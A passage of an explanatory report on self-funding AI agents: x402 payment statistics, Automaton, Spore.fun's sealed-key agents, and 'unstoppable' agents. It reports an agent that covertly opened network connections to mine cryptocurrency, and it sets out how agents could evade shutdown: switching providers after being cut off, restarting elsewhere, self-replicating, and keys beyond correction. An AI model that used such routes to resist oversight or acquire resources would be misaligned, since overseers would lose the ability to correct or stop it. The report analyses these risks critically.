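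| Result of the test | Share of payments | Share of value | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet paid itself, or the money stayed in a completely closed group | 21.20% | 54.08% | $23.9 million |
| Internal: payer and recipient belonged to the same linked group, but some money left it | 63.78% | 16.82% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed: the money reached an address with no known link to the payer | 15.02% | 29.09% | $12.8 million |

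Most of the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025. All three stopped within the same two seconds on 28 November, about two weeks before the project cited its 100 million payments. A wallet that pays itself can record any volume, because sending the same $1 a million times counts as $1 million of trade. This is why the fictitious payments make up a fifth of all payments by number but more than half by value.

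The largest internal group belonged to an operator called lnpay. Its funder put in $10,000 and gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, for a total of $415,765, and 98.3% of that money went back to the funder. Because the remaining $6,917 left the group, Ling and colleagues classed the payments as internal rather than fictitious. Another group, t54, made 29.5 million payments, and fewer than 1% of them went to anyone outside the group. A company named t54 labs belongs to the x402 Foundation.

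The internal payments could have an innocent explanation, and Ling and colleagues say nothing about anyone's motives. A company might hold wallets for its customers, charge them by card, and use x402 to keep its own accounts. Ling and colleagues allow for this when they define the category, but their summary describes 85% of all payments as operators paying their own addresses, which the test can't prove. Either way, payments inside one company's books are not separate purchases by independent customers.

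The grouping could also contain errors. The three largest internal groups show signs of a link besides shared funding, such as money returned to the funder within seconds. If every group without such a sign consisted of unrelated parties, fictitious and internal payments together would fall from 85% to 72% of the total.

### Between $187,861 and $20.3 million

Ling and colleagues give two figures for spending by independent buyers because the ledger alone can't establish a single one. It records transfers of money, but not whether a server delivered anything in return.

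The upper figure, $20,258,746, includes every payment that the researchers could not prove fictitious. It covers the internal payments, in case they were made on behalf of customers, and all payments to unknown addresses. Some of those addresses probably belong to the payers, who may have hidden the link better. Leaving out the internal payments would lower the upper figure to $12.8 million.

The lower figure, $187,861, is the part of the unattributed money that went to sellers listed in Coinbase's catalogue. It is the strongest evidence of real purchases because these sellers advertise a service that somebody might want. The figure leaves out sellers who deal privately or advertise elsewhere, so it may miss some real purchases. It could also be too high if a listed seller has an undetected link to its buyers.

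The upper figure is 108 times the lower one. Quoting either alone would be misleading, because the upper figure counts every unexplained transfer as a sale and the lower one treats every unlisted seller as a fake. To narrow the gap, Ling and colleagues had seven people judge a sample of 500 payers and trained models on their judgements. The models classed 88% of the unattributed payers as likely to be artificial. The researchers left this result out of their bounds because real and fake agents behave so alike that the judges may have been wrong.

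The catalogue gives little reason to expect a figure near the top. Its 25,163 listings on Base shared only 811 addresses, and two mass producers accounted for 77% of the listings. Of the addresses, 624 had received at least one payment, and half of those had earned less than $4 in total. When the researchers contacted the 910 web hosts in the catalogue, 474 answered with a working request for payment.

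One finding does point to real demand. Among payers with at least 50 payments, those who bought from listed sellers were much more active at some hours of the day than at others, while the fictitious and internal payers were almost equally active at all hours. The listed sellers' business seems to have followed people's working hours, though software may have signed all the payments.

### Why a large count is cheap to produce

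Ling and colleagues estimate that an operator could reproduce all 136.7 million payments for about $355,583 in network fees, with a range of $96,000 to $554,000. The operator would not spend the $44.1 million itself, because the same dollars can go from payer to seller and back repeatedly.

The facilitators paid those, so Lnpay's 31.6 million payments cost the operator at most the $6,917 that never came back. There were also rewards for making many payments. Public rankings order x402 services by number of payments, and the promoters of several crypto tokens cite that number.

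On 1 January 2026 Coinbase began to charge for each payment through its facilitator. The daily total fell by about 684,000, the largest lasting drop in the period. Some of the big groups were closing down in the same days, so Ling and colleagues could not separate the effect of the new fee from the effect of those closures.

The number of payers had already been falling while the number of payments rose, whereas a service that is catching on with the public would normally gain customers. In October 2025, 175,234 addresses made about 23 payments each. In December, 46,791 addresses made 920 each.

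### Is it only test traffic?

Low-value test payments are normal for a new protocol. Developers pay their own servers to check that the code works, and facilitators covered the fees to encourage experimentation. The many sellers who have earned less than $4 fit this explanation. Levine, an investor at a16z crypto, made a related defence in March 2026 after finding that the published figures disagreed. Bloomberg had reported $24 million of agent payments in 30 days. Levine found $3 million on the blockchain for the same period, and $1.6 million after an analyst had filtered out wallets that traded with themselves. Levine thought the gap showed how young the field was, and that Stripe, Cloudflare and Google had added x402 because of what agents might buy later rather than the current volume of payments.

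This is a reasonable defence of the companies that invest in x402, but a weaker defence of the payment counts. Testing a payment system does not require 27 million payments from a wallet to itself, and even honest test payments are not purchases.

Jin and colleagues later counted 11,641,544 payments on Base in the 30 days before 3 August 2026, worth $639,049 in total, or 5.5 cents each on average. That is 388,051 payments a day, compared with about 145,500 in Ling and colleagues' count for the first half of the year. Jin and colleagues conclude that x402 has established an active market of frequent, small purchases, but they did not test whether buyers and sellers were independent. Ling and colleagues traced a jump of 395,309 payments a day in June to one payer and one recipient. A similar pair could account for all of the daily average that Jin and colleagues found, but nobody has checked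 whether one did.

The July count also shows 84,314 sellers and 16,892 buyers. Jin and colleagues read this as a broad supply of services, but most of the sellers are more likely to be unadvertised addresses than separate businesses, since the catalogue on Base led to only 811 addresses in June.

In October 2026 the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis put the total at more than 138 million payments on Base. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports the optimistic interpretation that developers must be making such purchases part of their daily work, because money is leaving wallets faster and their owners keep refilling them. FintecDaily reports more than 165 million payments across all networks by September, worth over $50 million. It says 87% were for 10 cents or less, and the most common purchase was the use of an AI model.

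The Chainalysis total does not match the academic ones. Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million payments through 23 June, and adding the July payments found by Jin and colleagues would bring that to 148 million, so Chainalysis must be counting by a narrower rule. Refilled wallets are weaker evidence than they appear. Ling and colleagues found that wallets in the internal groups stayed active longer than the customers of listed sellers, as one would expect if an operator keeps topping them up.

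x402 is spreading beyond Base all the same. Daodu (2026), in *AI Agents Made 8 Million Payments on the XRP Ledger*, reports that number for a single month on a blockchain that hardly featured in earlier counts. To tell whether it represents demand, somebody would have to trace the money as Ling and colleagues did, or obtain proof from outside the ledger that sellers delivered what buyers had paid for. The receipt in x402 confirms only the payment.

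## Automaton, an agent meant to earn its own running costs

x402 lets an agent spend money, but a person usually has to keep refilling the wallet. In February 2026 a developer named Sigil Wen released Automaton, an agent that is supposed to refill its own wallet by selling things, and that stops when the money runs out. The idea is almost as old as Bitcoin.

### Software that owns itself

In 2011 a forum user called julz described programs that would cover their running costs with bitcoin payments, according to Bitcoin Wiki's *Agent*, and the Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell developed the idea in the same discussion. Maxwell's *StorJ* (2011) imagines a file-sharing service that charges by use. A customer sends enough bitcoin for 24 hours of storage and one download, then uploads a file. Each day of storage and each byte transferred reduces the file's balance. When the balance turns negative,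 nobody can download the file, and if it stays negative too long, the service deletes it.

The same rule can apply to the whole service. In the version on Bitcoin Wiki, the program uses its earnings to rent its own server, and if it makes a profit, it rents more servers and starts copies of itself.

Mike Hearn, another Bitcoin developer, extended the idea to cars. In the BBC's *Could driverless cars own themselves?*, he describes ownerless taxis that compete on an online market he calls Tradenet. A passenger posts a trip, the taxis bid for it, and the passenger's phone picks one based on its price and record of completed rides.

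Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, wrote several articles about such programs. His 2014 essay *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More* distinguished autonomous agents from decentralised autonomous organisations, in which software makes the central decisions and hires people for tasks it cannot do. An autonomous agent needs no particular human, and Buterin gave the computer virus as an existing example.

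Programs of that period could sell only the services their authors had written into them. Language models made it plausible that a program could look for work on its own.

### How Automaton works

Wen announced Automaton on X on 17 February 2026 as "the first AI that earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human". Christopher (2026) points out in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* that its components were not new. Agents already had wallets, x402 and a "heartbeat", a timer that wakes an agent at intervals to look for work. Wen combined these under the rule that the agent must earn enough to keep running.

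According to *Automaton*, Conway Research's description of the project's open-source code, a person downloads and starts the program, which generates an Ethereum wallet and asks for a name, the creator's address and a first instruction. It then opens an account with Conway Cloud, Wen's server-rental service, by signing a message with its new private key. The signature replaces the usual email address, card and identity check. The agent pays Conway Cloud in stablecoins for Linux servers, domain names, and calls to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others.

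On each turn, the program sends the model its identity, its credit balance and the history so far. The model chooses a tool, such as running a command or making a payment, and receives the result. With plenty of credit, the agent uses a frontier model. When credit runs low, it switches to a cheaper model and drops non-essential tasks. If credit falls further, it makes as few model calls as possible while it looks for income, and at zero it stops. An agent that does well can rent another server, fund a new wallet, start a copy of itself on that server and give the copy its own first instruction.

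An Automaton can also rewrite its own code, apart from a few protected files. One of these is a constitution of three laws, which every copy inherits:

1. Never harm a human, and never deceive, defraud or steal, even to survive. When in doubt, do not act.
2. Earn money only through honest work that others pay for voluntarily, without spam or scams.
3. Never deny being an AI or misrepresent what you have done, but do not obey strangers. The creator may audit everything.

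Conway Research calls the laws immutable, which is true only in the sense that the agent can't edit the file. A model can still break a rule, and the licence lets anyone change the code, so a creator can delete the laws before starting the agent.

### How long the money lasts

An agent with balance B, daily cost c and daily income r lasts B/(c − r) days if r is less than c. If r is at least c, it can in principle run indefinitely. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper on agents that support themselves, divides the cost into model calls, outside tools, servers, transaction fees, and waste from failed attempts.

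Servers are cheap. CodeSandbox, which rents out cloud machines, charges $0.0743 an hour for its smallest machine, or $1.78 a day. Spending on models varies much more. An agent that blogs as samiopenlife reported spending $2,370 on model calls in 79 days, or $30 a day. Dutch AI Agents, in *We started as four AI agents with $100. Now we're two*, put the total cost of two agents at about €1 a day, which they treat as roughly $1. On iLands, a platform whose agents look for paid work, the average agent used about $0.23 a day in September 2026, according to a statement by its founder, Kaixin Tang, that Smith (2026) reposted.

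Samiopenlife earned $50 in its 79 days, or about 63 cents a day. The table shows how long $100 would last at each of these costs, first without income and then with samiopenlife's.

| What the money pays for | Daily cost | No income | Income of $0.63 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average agent on iLands | $0.23 | 435 days | Indefinitely |
| The two agents of Dutch AI Agents | About $1 | 100 days | 270 days |
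| Smallest CodeSandbox machine, without model calls | $1.78 | 56 days | 87 days |
| Model calls of samiopenlife | $30 | 3.3 days | 3.4 days |

The same income nearly triples the time of the Dutch agents and gives samiopenlife less than two extra hours.

At the average x402 price of 5.5 cents, an agent would need 33 sales a day to pay for the smallest server and 546 to cover samiopenlife's model calls. Few sellers come close to this. The median paid seller in Coinbase's catalogue has earned under $4 in total, enough to rent the server for little more than two days.

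The formula assumes that cost and income stay the same, but an Automaton cuts its costs as its balance falls. Fortune Cat, an agent on Conway Cloud, reported that smaller models saved it about 90% on model calls. With that saving, an agent spending $30 a day could run on its last dollar for 8 hours instead of 48 minutes, although it may also earn less with a weaker model. An agent that starts a copy and gives it half its balance halves its own remaining time, unless the copy sends money back.

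Irregular income is a bigger problem. Suppose an agent has $20, costs $2 a day to run, and has a 1 in 30 chance each day of landing a $75 job. Its average income is $2.50 a day, so by the formula it should never run out. But its money lasts only 10 days without a job, and the chance of going that long without one is (29/30)^10, or 71%. An agent that is profitable on average will therefore often run out of money before its first job, unless somebody gives it a larger starting balance.

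### What the agents have earned

Nobody has published a reliable figure for what Automatons earn. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen said that thousands of them were running. He was counting programs that checked the code-hosting site GitHub for updates, which shows that people had installed Automatons but not that the agents had customers. Wen was vague about which strategies made money, and argued that an agent with a profitable one, for example on a prediction market, has the same reason as a human trader to keep it secret.

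Wen also said that each time he loaded another $1,000 in server credits, the agents used it up within minutes, and that he had reached the limits of his personal credit cards trying to keep up. So at least in the first days, Wen himself was paying for many of the servers.

The public ledger can't show whether Automaton earns its own running costs. It records every payment into a known wallet, but a customer's payment looks the same as a top-up from the creator, and Automaton comes with a command for making top-ups.

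The most detailed account from Conway Cloud is *Surviving as an AI Agent*, which Tiphis presents as the work of the agent Fortune Cat. After more than 230 hours, Fortune Cat had $7.61 in credit left and had started 371 worker agents, all of which had stopped. The article lists four sources of income that supposedly work, beginning with tips for technical articles, but gives no earnings for any of them.

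Agents elsewhere have reported more figures, and most show poor results. samiopenlife covered about 2% of its costs, and all five of its sources of income failed within 40 days. One marketplace rejected every bid, another never produced any jobs, and a publishing site limited how often the agent could post.

The Dutch agents began with $100 and had 113.89 USDC in May 2026, but the increase may not be profit, because Dutch AI Agency lists top-ups among the wallet's transfers. The wallet's private key is on one laptop, and a human operator named Leon sends the agents messages over Telegram. On 4 May the project moved almost all the money to another address.

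Academic work has mostly built ways for agents to spend money rather than earn it. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent that runs on a public blockchain. A protocol charges the agent's account for every cycle and does not run the next one if the balance is too low. A patron had covered the agent's costs up to when the paper was written, and the paper describes an agent that earns its own running costs as "not yet realised".

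Some agents have found paying customers. Bronsdon (2026), in *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’*, describes an iLands agent called Sarah Kelly that offered him an article by email. He paid $5 for it and another $3 for a longer version. At the platform's average spending, $8 would keep an agent running for about 35 days. Bronsdon paid through a credit card link, so the agent's first outside income came through the kind of gatekeeper that Wen wants to remove.

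Other iLands agents survive largely because the company supports them. New ones start with credits worth $3 to $10, enough for 13 to 43 days at the average rate of spending, and Tang said the company was covering much of the computing cost. This support probably explains why only 173 of more than 27,000 agents had run out of credits and gone into "Deep Rest", an inactive state they can leave if they receive more money. By 23 October, iLands reported 77,508 active agents.

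Their search for work has annoyed many people. At least six of the agents contacted Smith within two days. Koebler (2026) reported in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* that the agents were doing useless tasks and then begging for money. Sending another email costs almost nothing, so an agent short of money has good reason to write to as many strangers as it can. The second law of Automaton's constitution forbids spam, but iLands agents do not run under that constitution.

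An AI can run a profitable business in more favourable conditions. Anthropic had its model Claude run a shop, which began to make money in the second phase of the experiment, after Anthropic set clearer business goals and added a second AI as chief executive. Anthropic suspects the shop may have succeeded despite this executive, which approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. The shop operated within Anthropic's own set-up, so its results are weak evidence of how an agent would do if it had to find a server and customers by itself.

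### Who can still stop an Automaton

Even an agent with plenty of money depends on companies that can refuse to serve it.

| Gatekeeper | How it can stop or hinder the agent | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic | Refuse its model calls, so that the program runs but cannot decide anything | Use another provider, or an open model such as Kimi K2.5 |
| Server host | Suspend or switch off the machine | Restart elsewhere, if a copy of the program and its key survives |
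| Domain registrar | Suspend the domain, so that customers can't find the agent's website | Register a new domain and win its customers back |
| Stablecoin issuer, such as Circle | Freeze the USDC at its address | Spend other tokens, if it has any |
| Facilitator | Refuse to submit its x402 payments | Ask the seller to use another facilitator or accept a direct transfer |

In the survival formula, a freeze reduces the usable balance to zero, and losing a domain reduces income. A host's refusal is worse because it stops the agent whatever its balance, as *Self-Sovereign Agent* points out.

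Hosts suspend customers for ordinary reasons. In *Sprites suspended with zero warning*, a customer of the host Fly.io describes losing access to several machines over an unpaid balance. The customer bought $25 of credit, which went towards the debt but didn't restore service, and had to buy another $25. An agent might have enough money to restore service but fail to work out what the host required.

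Hosts can have gatekeepers of their own. In *Trial time consumed during Platform Outage*, a complaint to the host Railway, taulespueyo blames a May 2026 outage on Google Cloud, which had suspended Railway's account. Wen has bought physical servers for Conway Cloud, which should reduce this risk, though the servers still need space, power and an internet connection.

An Automaton is more fragile than the table suggests, because it buys its servers, model calls and domains from a single company, Conway. OKX's *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment*, an unsigned post, describes the services behind the open-source agent as closed, with model calls passing through Conway's server, which manages the access keys for the model companies. If that is right, OpenAI could cut off every Automaton that reaches its models this way by closing one account, and Conway could cut off any agent by cancelling its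 access.

Other companies sell some of the same services. For example, EigenCloud's *Billing* page offers computing credits for USDC. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) presents a program much closer to Maxwell's sketch. The program pays bitcoin for commercial servers through a third-party marketplace and starts copies of itself on them. An agent can thus become less dependent on any one host, though it will always need somewhere to run.

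The creator also belongs on the list, because anyone who runs an Automaton on their own computer can read its key and switch it off.

### Wen and Buterin

Wen argues that AI is limited by permission rather than intelligence. He writes in Automaton's description that "the most intelligent system ever built cannot buy a $5 server". A model can write the code for a website, but a person still has to log in to the host, buy the domain and approve the payment. He expects agents to outnumber human users of the internet, and thinks it is safer to build them in public than in private.

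Buterin replied on 19 February, beginning "Bro, this is wrong." ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* reports that he objected to "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs", meaning that people would have less chance to notice and correct what an AI does. He wrote that for now this produces "slop" that solves nobody's problems. Once AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous, he argued, a longer feedback distance raises the risk of an irreversible outcome that is bad for humanity.

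Buterin's second objection was to the word "sovereign". CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI* reports his complaint that Automaton depends on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that ignoring this dependence was "the very mentality that Ethereum is at war with".

Wen is right that permission is an obstacle, and Conway Cloud removes part of it by letting a program open an account with only a key. But Wen still had to use his own credit cards to satisfy the upstream companies. Permission also does not explain why agents that already had servers and money earned so little. Samiopenlife could spend $30 a day and found almost no buyers. The posting limits it met support Wen's argument, but the rejected bids do not. These are only a few self-reported cases, and Fortune Cat used a cheap model by default. Stronger models may well earn more,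 but that would mean limited intelligence was also an obstacle.

The case for building in public is weaker if Conway Cloud is closed. Anyone can read Automaton's code, but outsiders then couldn't see what the agents do on Conway Cloud, apart from their payments on the ledger.

The list of gatekeepers supports Buterin's point about sovereignty, although his example, the model provider, is one of the easier ones to replace. An agent can switch models far more easily than it can recover frozen USDC or restart after losing its only server.

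Buterin's point about feedback is harder to test. Wen's second law suggests that customers could provide the feedback, since an agent that makes nothing people want will run out of money. That works only if the agent's income comes from satisfied customers. Company subsidies have kept thousands of iLands agents running regardless, and the people who received their unwanted emails had no say in whether the agents continued. Still, this is evidence of nuisance rather than of the irreversible harm Buterin fears, which would require far more capable agents that people could not easily stop.

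Answering one of the two objections would strengthen the other. Developers could address the charge of false sovereignty by replacing each company on the list with a service that cannot refuse anyone. But those companies are among the few parties able to intervene when an agent's creator does not, so removing them would increase the distance that worries Buterin. He avoids this conflict by rejecting Wen's goal and favouring AI that extends what people can do, which he has called "mecha suits for the human mind". Christopher shares his doubts about unsupervised agents but wants more experiments like Automaton in controlled settings, to study how an agent behaves when its survival depends on earning money.

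## Spore.fun and agents whose keys no person holds

Anyone who runs an Automaton on their own computer can read its private key and take its money. The makers of Spore.fun tried to prevent this. Spore.fun is a group of AI agents that issue their own crypto tokens, use the proceeds to rent trusted hardware, and start successor agents. Marvin Tong and a team at Phala Network launched it on 25 December 2024. Phala is a marketplace where independent owners rent out machines with trusted hardware in return for crypto.

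### How the agents fund themselves

Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, followed the project from January to April 2025. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, traced the agents' tokens on the Solana blockchain, and interviewed two of the core developers. They describe a cycle with five steps:

1. A new agent starts up in Phala's trusted hardware. It runs on ElizaOS, which gives it a memory and tools.
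2. It creates a wallet and an X account, and issues a token on Pump.fun, the site where GOAT began.
3. It promotes the token on X and pays for its computing from its token treasury.
4. If the token's fully diluted valuation reaches $500,000, the agent may start successors. This is the token's market capitalisation, but counting all the tokens that will ever exist.
5. If the token misses that threshold within a set time, such as 14 days, the agent shuts down and its remaining money goes to a shared treasury.

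Each successor receives its parent's settings with some random changes, for example to how often it posts. People who hold the parent's token also vote on the successor's characteristics and purpose, according to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025).

Unlike an Automaton, which is supposed to find customers, a Spore.fun agent needs only speculators. The cycle therefore favours agents that attract attention to a token, whether or not they do anything useful.

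### Thirteen successors in five months

The cycle worked as designed for a while. The original agent started two successors, Adam and Eve, which started six more. Those six started four, and those four started one. The average number of successors per agent fell from three for Adam and Eve to 0.67 and then 0.25, and a line that averages less than one will die out. By 18 May 2025 only the original agent was still running. Its token had a market capitalisation of $1.1 million and its wallet held $114,072. That would pay for samiopenlife's model calls, at $30 a day, for more than ten years, unless much of it was in the agent's own token, which might be hard to sell.

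Much of the trouble came from snipers, meaning traders and bots that watched the parents' wallets on the public ledger. When a parent launched a successor's token, the snipers bought the initial supply in the same block, before ordinary buyers could. Hu and Rong write that this wiped out "Generation 1", by which they must mean the first launches, since the original agent survived. The developers responded by spreading the money over seven launches and keeping the one that snipers had affected least. Ordinary buyers complained that this was unfair. The developers then had the agent launch tokens at random, abandon any that attracted suspicious buying, and announce a token's address only once the buying looked normal.

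People wrote both of these defences, although Phala says that the agents evolve without human intervention. People also shaped the best-known case of apparent independence. When a developer proposed adding "community DNA", traits suggested by the public, to the next agents, Adam posted that it wanted "no human-interaction features" in its successors, while Eve responded favourably. The two ran identical code, and Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the agents' separate memories and the randomness of language models, not to intention. The agents' responses influenced the design, but Tong decided how, and wrote separate rules for the two lines.

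### Making a key that the deployer never sees

To create a key that no person holds, the host loads the agent's program into the shielded area of the processor, and the hardware records a hash of the code. The program generates a private key there and reveals only the matching address. It can request an attestation that covers both the hash and the address, so outsiders can link the wallet to the program. The program then signs its transactions inside the hardware, and the deployer sees only the signed results.

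A social media account is harder to isolate because its owner can reset the password. Nous Research faced this problem with an agent called tee_hee_he. The program generated the account's password inside trusted hardware, and the developers left the account without a phone number and used an email service that offered no recovery, so that they could not reset it. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* notes that the design included a timed release, so the developers could not act as the agent during the run but could recover access afterwards.

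Updates to an agent's code can undo the protection. A developer interviewed for Hu, Liu and Rong's *Trustless Autonomy* (2025) describes a service that manages keys for sealed agents. The agent's makers choose whether one person, several people signing together, or a vote on the blockchain must approve new code. If a new version inherits the old wallet, whoever approves updates could approve a version that reveals the key. A buyer therefore needs to know who can change an agent's code before believing that nobody can get its key.

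### What attestation leaves unproved

Attestation proves that a particular program is running and that the host has not altered it. This is almost enough to predict what a program that adds up numbers will do, but an agent's behavior also depends on its model and on everything it reads.

Spore.fun's agents stored every reply and mention they received on X, and used these memories when they wrote new posts. Trolls found that an agent would start to echo an insult if they repeated it often enough. Others kept posting about "Betty's token" until an agent treated the token as its own. An attestation would have been valid throughout both attacks, because nobody had changed the code.

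Also, if a sealed program sends its questions to a model running on an AI company's servers, the attestation covers the program but not the model.

Secret code makes an agent even harder to judge. Allen and colleagues describe a possible remedy, in which a language model inside trusted hardware reads the code and publishes a safety score. The score is tied to the code's hash, so users can check that their agent runs the code the model examined. Allen and colleagues leave open whether someone could write code that passes such an audit and still hides a backdoor. Even a perfect audit of the code would not have prevented the attacks on Spore.fun's memory.

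### Why builders want agents that nobody controls

Hu and colleagues asked people who build such agents why they do it. They interviewed 13 people, mostly developers, founders and researchers, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They also analysed ten recordings of public talks and panels, eight of them from a 2025 summit on AI agents and Ethereum.

The main motive was distrust of people. One developer said investors trust these agents because the agent holds the private keys, "so it won't be dumped", meaning the creator cannot suddenly sell the agent's tokens. Another wanted proof that nobody had tampered with an agent before people deposited money with it. Participants also liked being able to check votes and payments on the ledger, and having an agent carry out a group's decisions without waiting for someone to be available to sign.

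Sealing the key addresses the fear of a dishonest creator, but it doesn't stop other token holders from selling whenever they like, or protect against outsiders such as Spore.fun's snipers. It also doesn't make the agent honest. One participant said that AIs "are not going to trick people like humans do", but this is a poor assumption about language models, as Hu and colleagues point out in their discussion of deception and error.

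Sealing an agent stops people from manipulating it but also from correcting it, and the interviews show that the builders have not resolved this conflict. A kill switch would allow correction but would give somebody the control that sealing was meant to remove. On one participant's app, agents had already published posts that broke the community's norms and that nobody could delete. Another participant said it is technically very difficult to prove that an agent has shut down for good and will not restart elsewhere.

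Not all builders think that sealing an agent frees them from responsibility. One, discussing an agent whose token somebody else had launched, said the team still controlled whether the agent ran, "so legally we remain responsible for whatever it does".

This is good evidence of what builders believe, but the sample is small and the researchers found many participants through other participants. They did not set out to interview people who had bought an agent's token and lost money.

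A participant also revealed that Spore.fun has a kill switch. The server stops running an agent if the market value of its token falls for two weeks. According to the 2025 case study, the developers can also terminate any agent at will. But according to a later paper, *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026), even the original developers cannot terminate the agents once they are running. The earlier accounts are more convincing because they draw on interviews with developers and describe how the switch works, while the later paper does not explain the change. The developers may therefore be unable to take an agent's money but still able to turn it off.

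### Infrastructural hardness

*Sovereign Agents* is more useful for its general framework. Hu and Rong use the term infrastructural hardness for how strongly the systems underneath an agent resist any one party's attempt to change it or shut it down. They divide those systems into six layers:

- cables and data centres
- the internet's protocols
- the blockchain
- the network that matches computing jobs with hosts
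- the trusted hardware
- the agent itself, with its model, memory and keys

An agent's hardness increases if many independent machines can run it, if only the agent has its keys, if no single party can change its code, and if it has enough money to pay a new provider when an old one drops out. Hardness is a way to measure what the IC3 researchers call execution autonomy.

An agent needs all six layers at once, so one weak layer can greatly reduce its chance of staying available. If each layer independently has a 95% chance of staying available for a year, the chance that all six do is 0.95^6, or 74%. If the agent also depends on an X account with a 50% chance of surviving the year, the chance falls to 37%, and no improvement to the six layers could raise it above 50%.

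This counts against Hu and Rong's near-maximum rating of Spore.fun. They mark Truth Terminal down because X could suspend its account, but Spore.fun's agents also relied on X to promote their tokens. They note in their own case study that X limits such accounts to 2,400 posts a day, requires a verified phone number from users of its developer tools, and reserves the right to suspend accounts it considers manipulative.

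### One harmful act and five parties

Hu and Rong argue that hardness leads to diffused accountability, where responsibility is spread across so many parties that none of them can fully answer for the agent. Suppose a sealed agent falsely announces on X that a large exchange will list its token. The price jumps, the agent sells its holdings, and buyers lose $100,000. The table covers each party in turn. Protocol voters are the people who vote on the rules of the network that supplies the agent's computing power.

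| Party | Part in the loss | Likely defence | Power to prevent or stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Wrote the program and chose to seal it | Never told the agent to lie, and can no longer change it | Could have limited its sales or added a kill switch before launch |
| Hardware maker | Made the chip that hides the agent from its host | Sells the same chip for many lawful uses and cannot see inside it | Can fix flaws in the chip, but cannot pick out one agent |
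| Node host | Ran the program for a fee | Could not see what the program was doing | Can switch off the machine |
| Protocol voters | Approved rules that let anyone run a program | Each had a small share of the votes and never voted on this agent | Can change the rules, if enough of them agree |
| Token holders | Funded the agent by buying its token | Did not know of the plan, and some lost money themselves | Can stop buying, and can vote on the traits of its successors |

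Hu and Rong compare this to what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands, in which many people contribute to an outcome but no single person meets the conditions for blame. In an organisation, an investigator can at least follow the chain of command, but here the parties may never have met, and each can blame another layer.

These defences are not equally good, however. The host's works only until somebody complains, because the host then knows enough to switch off the machine, even though it still cannot see inside. The designer's is the weakest, because somebody who knows that language models make mistakes and deliberately removes every means of correcting them can hardly cite the lack of control as a defence. Hu and Rong allow for something like this with "moral entanglement", the idea that people can be responsible for an agent's later actions without controlling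 it from day to day. The argument gets harder to apply to an agent's successors, especially after several rounds of random changes and votes by token holders.

Blaming the right person may not stop the harm, either. A court could order the designer to repay the $100,000 while the agent kept selling tokens. The host could stop the agent, but that wouldn't return anything to the buyers. Courts have begun to deal with such arguments in the Ooki DAO and Tornado Cash cases.

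### Crypto compared with a bank account

The false announcement would be fraud whether the buyers paid in crypto or by bank transfer. But Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that crypto makes possible three kinds of harm that don't arise when an agent has only ordinary money. They call these autonomy, anonymity and automaticity. In their example, somebody tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings by any means it likes, and the agent does so by creating a smart contract for a pyramid scheme.

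**Autonomy** here means that people cannot easily stop or reverse what the agent does. If the agent ran its scheme through a bank account, the bank could freeze the account and might recover some of the payments. A smart contract without an administrator would keep accepting deposits even after the agent had shut down. The difference is smaller for payments in USDC, since Circle can freeze them. Marino and Juels acknowledge this exception, and also that the Ethereum community has reversed transactions at least once.

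**Anonymity** means that investigators may be unable to connect the scheme with the agent or its operator. This problem is new, because banks know their customers' names. But anyone can follow money on a public ledger, while bank records are private. Marino and Juels also worry that observers will not be able to tell an agent's transactions from a person's. Banks have the same problem, because software using its owner's account can look like the owner.

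**Automaticity** means that a smart contract pays whoever meets its conditions, so strangers can do business without trusting each other. An agent could use this to offer a reward for stolen passwords. The closest equivalent for bank money is an escrow company, which holds a payment until the seller delivers. Its staff can refuse to handle a crime, and the police can question them. A smart contract has no such staff, so this harm is new as well. But the contract must be able to check that someone has met its conditions, which is much harder for physical events than for digital files.

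All three harms therefore go at least partly beyond what bank money allows, but they are less new compared with what human criminals already do with crypto. Juels and others described criminal smart contracts in 2016, years before agents built on language models. Marino and Juels anticipate this objection and reply that agents still add something new, because they work at scale, make mistakes and may pursue intermediate goals that nobody gave them.

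The reply has some support. Marino and Juels report that researchers at Alibaba found one of their agents opening hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had told it to. Unlike a human thief, who has to want the money, an agent may go after it as a step towards something else. The case also suggests that refusing to give an agent a wallet is not enough, since it may obtain cryptocurrency on its own.

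### Unstoppable autonomous agents

Allen and colleagues use the term "unstoppable autonomous agent" for an agent that nobody can shut down. They see two ways for one to appear. Somebody could deploy it on purpose, or an agent doing ordinary work could escape its restrictions and copy itself elsewhere. An escape could happen even if the agent's goal were harmless, because money and continued operation are useful for almost any goal, an idea researchers call instrumental convergence.

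Spore.fun's agents do not qualify, because they have a kill switch. To qualify, an agent would need a key that no person could use, a steady source of money, and a model that it could run without an AI company's permission. It would also have to restart on a new machine whenever a host switched it off. In August 2026, Allen and colleagues still considered copying to outside machines out of reach. In October, Zhou and Freeman reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026) that several models could do it in simplified tests.

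A copy still needs a machine to run on. A game developer interviewed for *Trustless Autonomy* said that most agents also collapse when somebody cuts off their data feeds or their access to outside services. The same developer said that an agent that existed entirely in smart contracts would be much harder to stop, but contracts cannot practically run a large language model.

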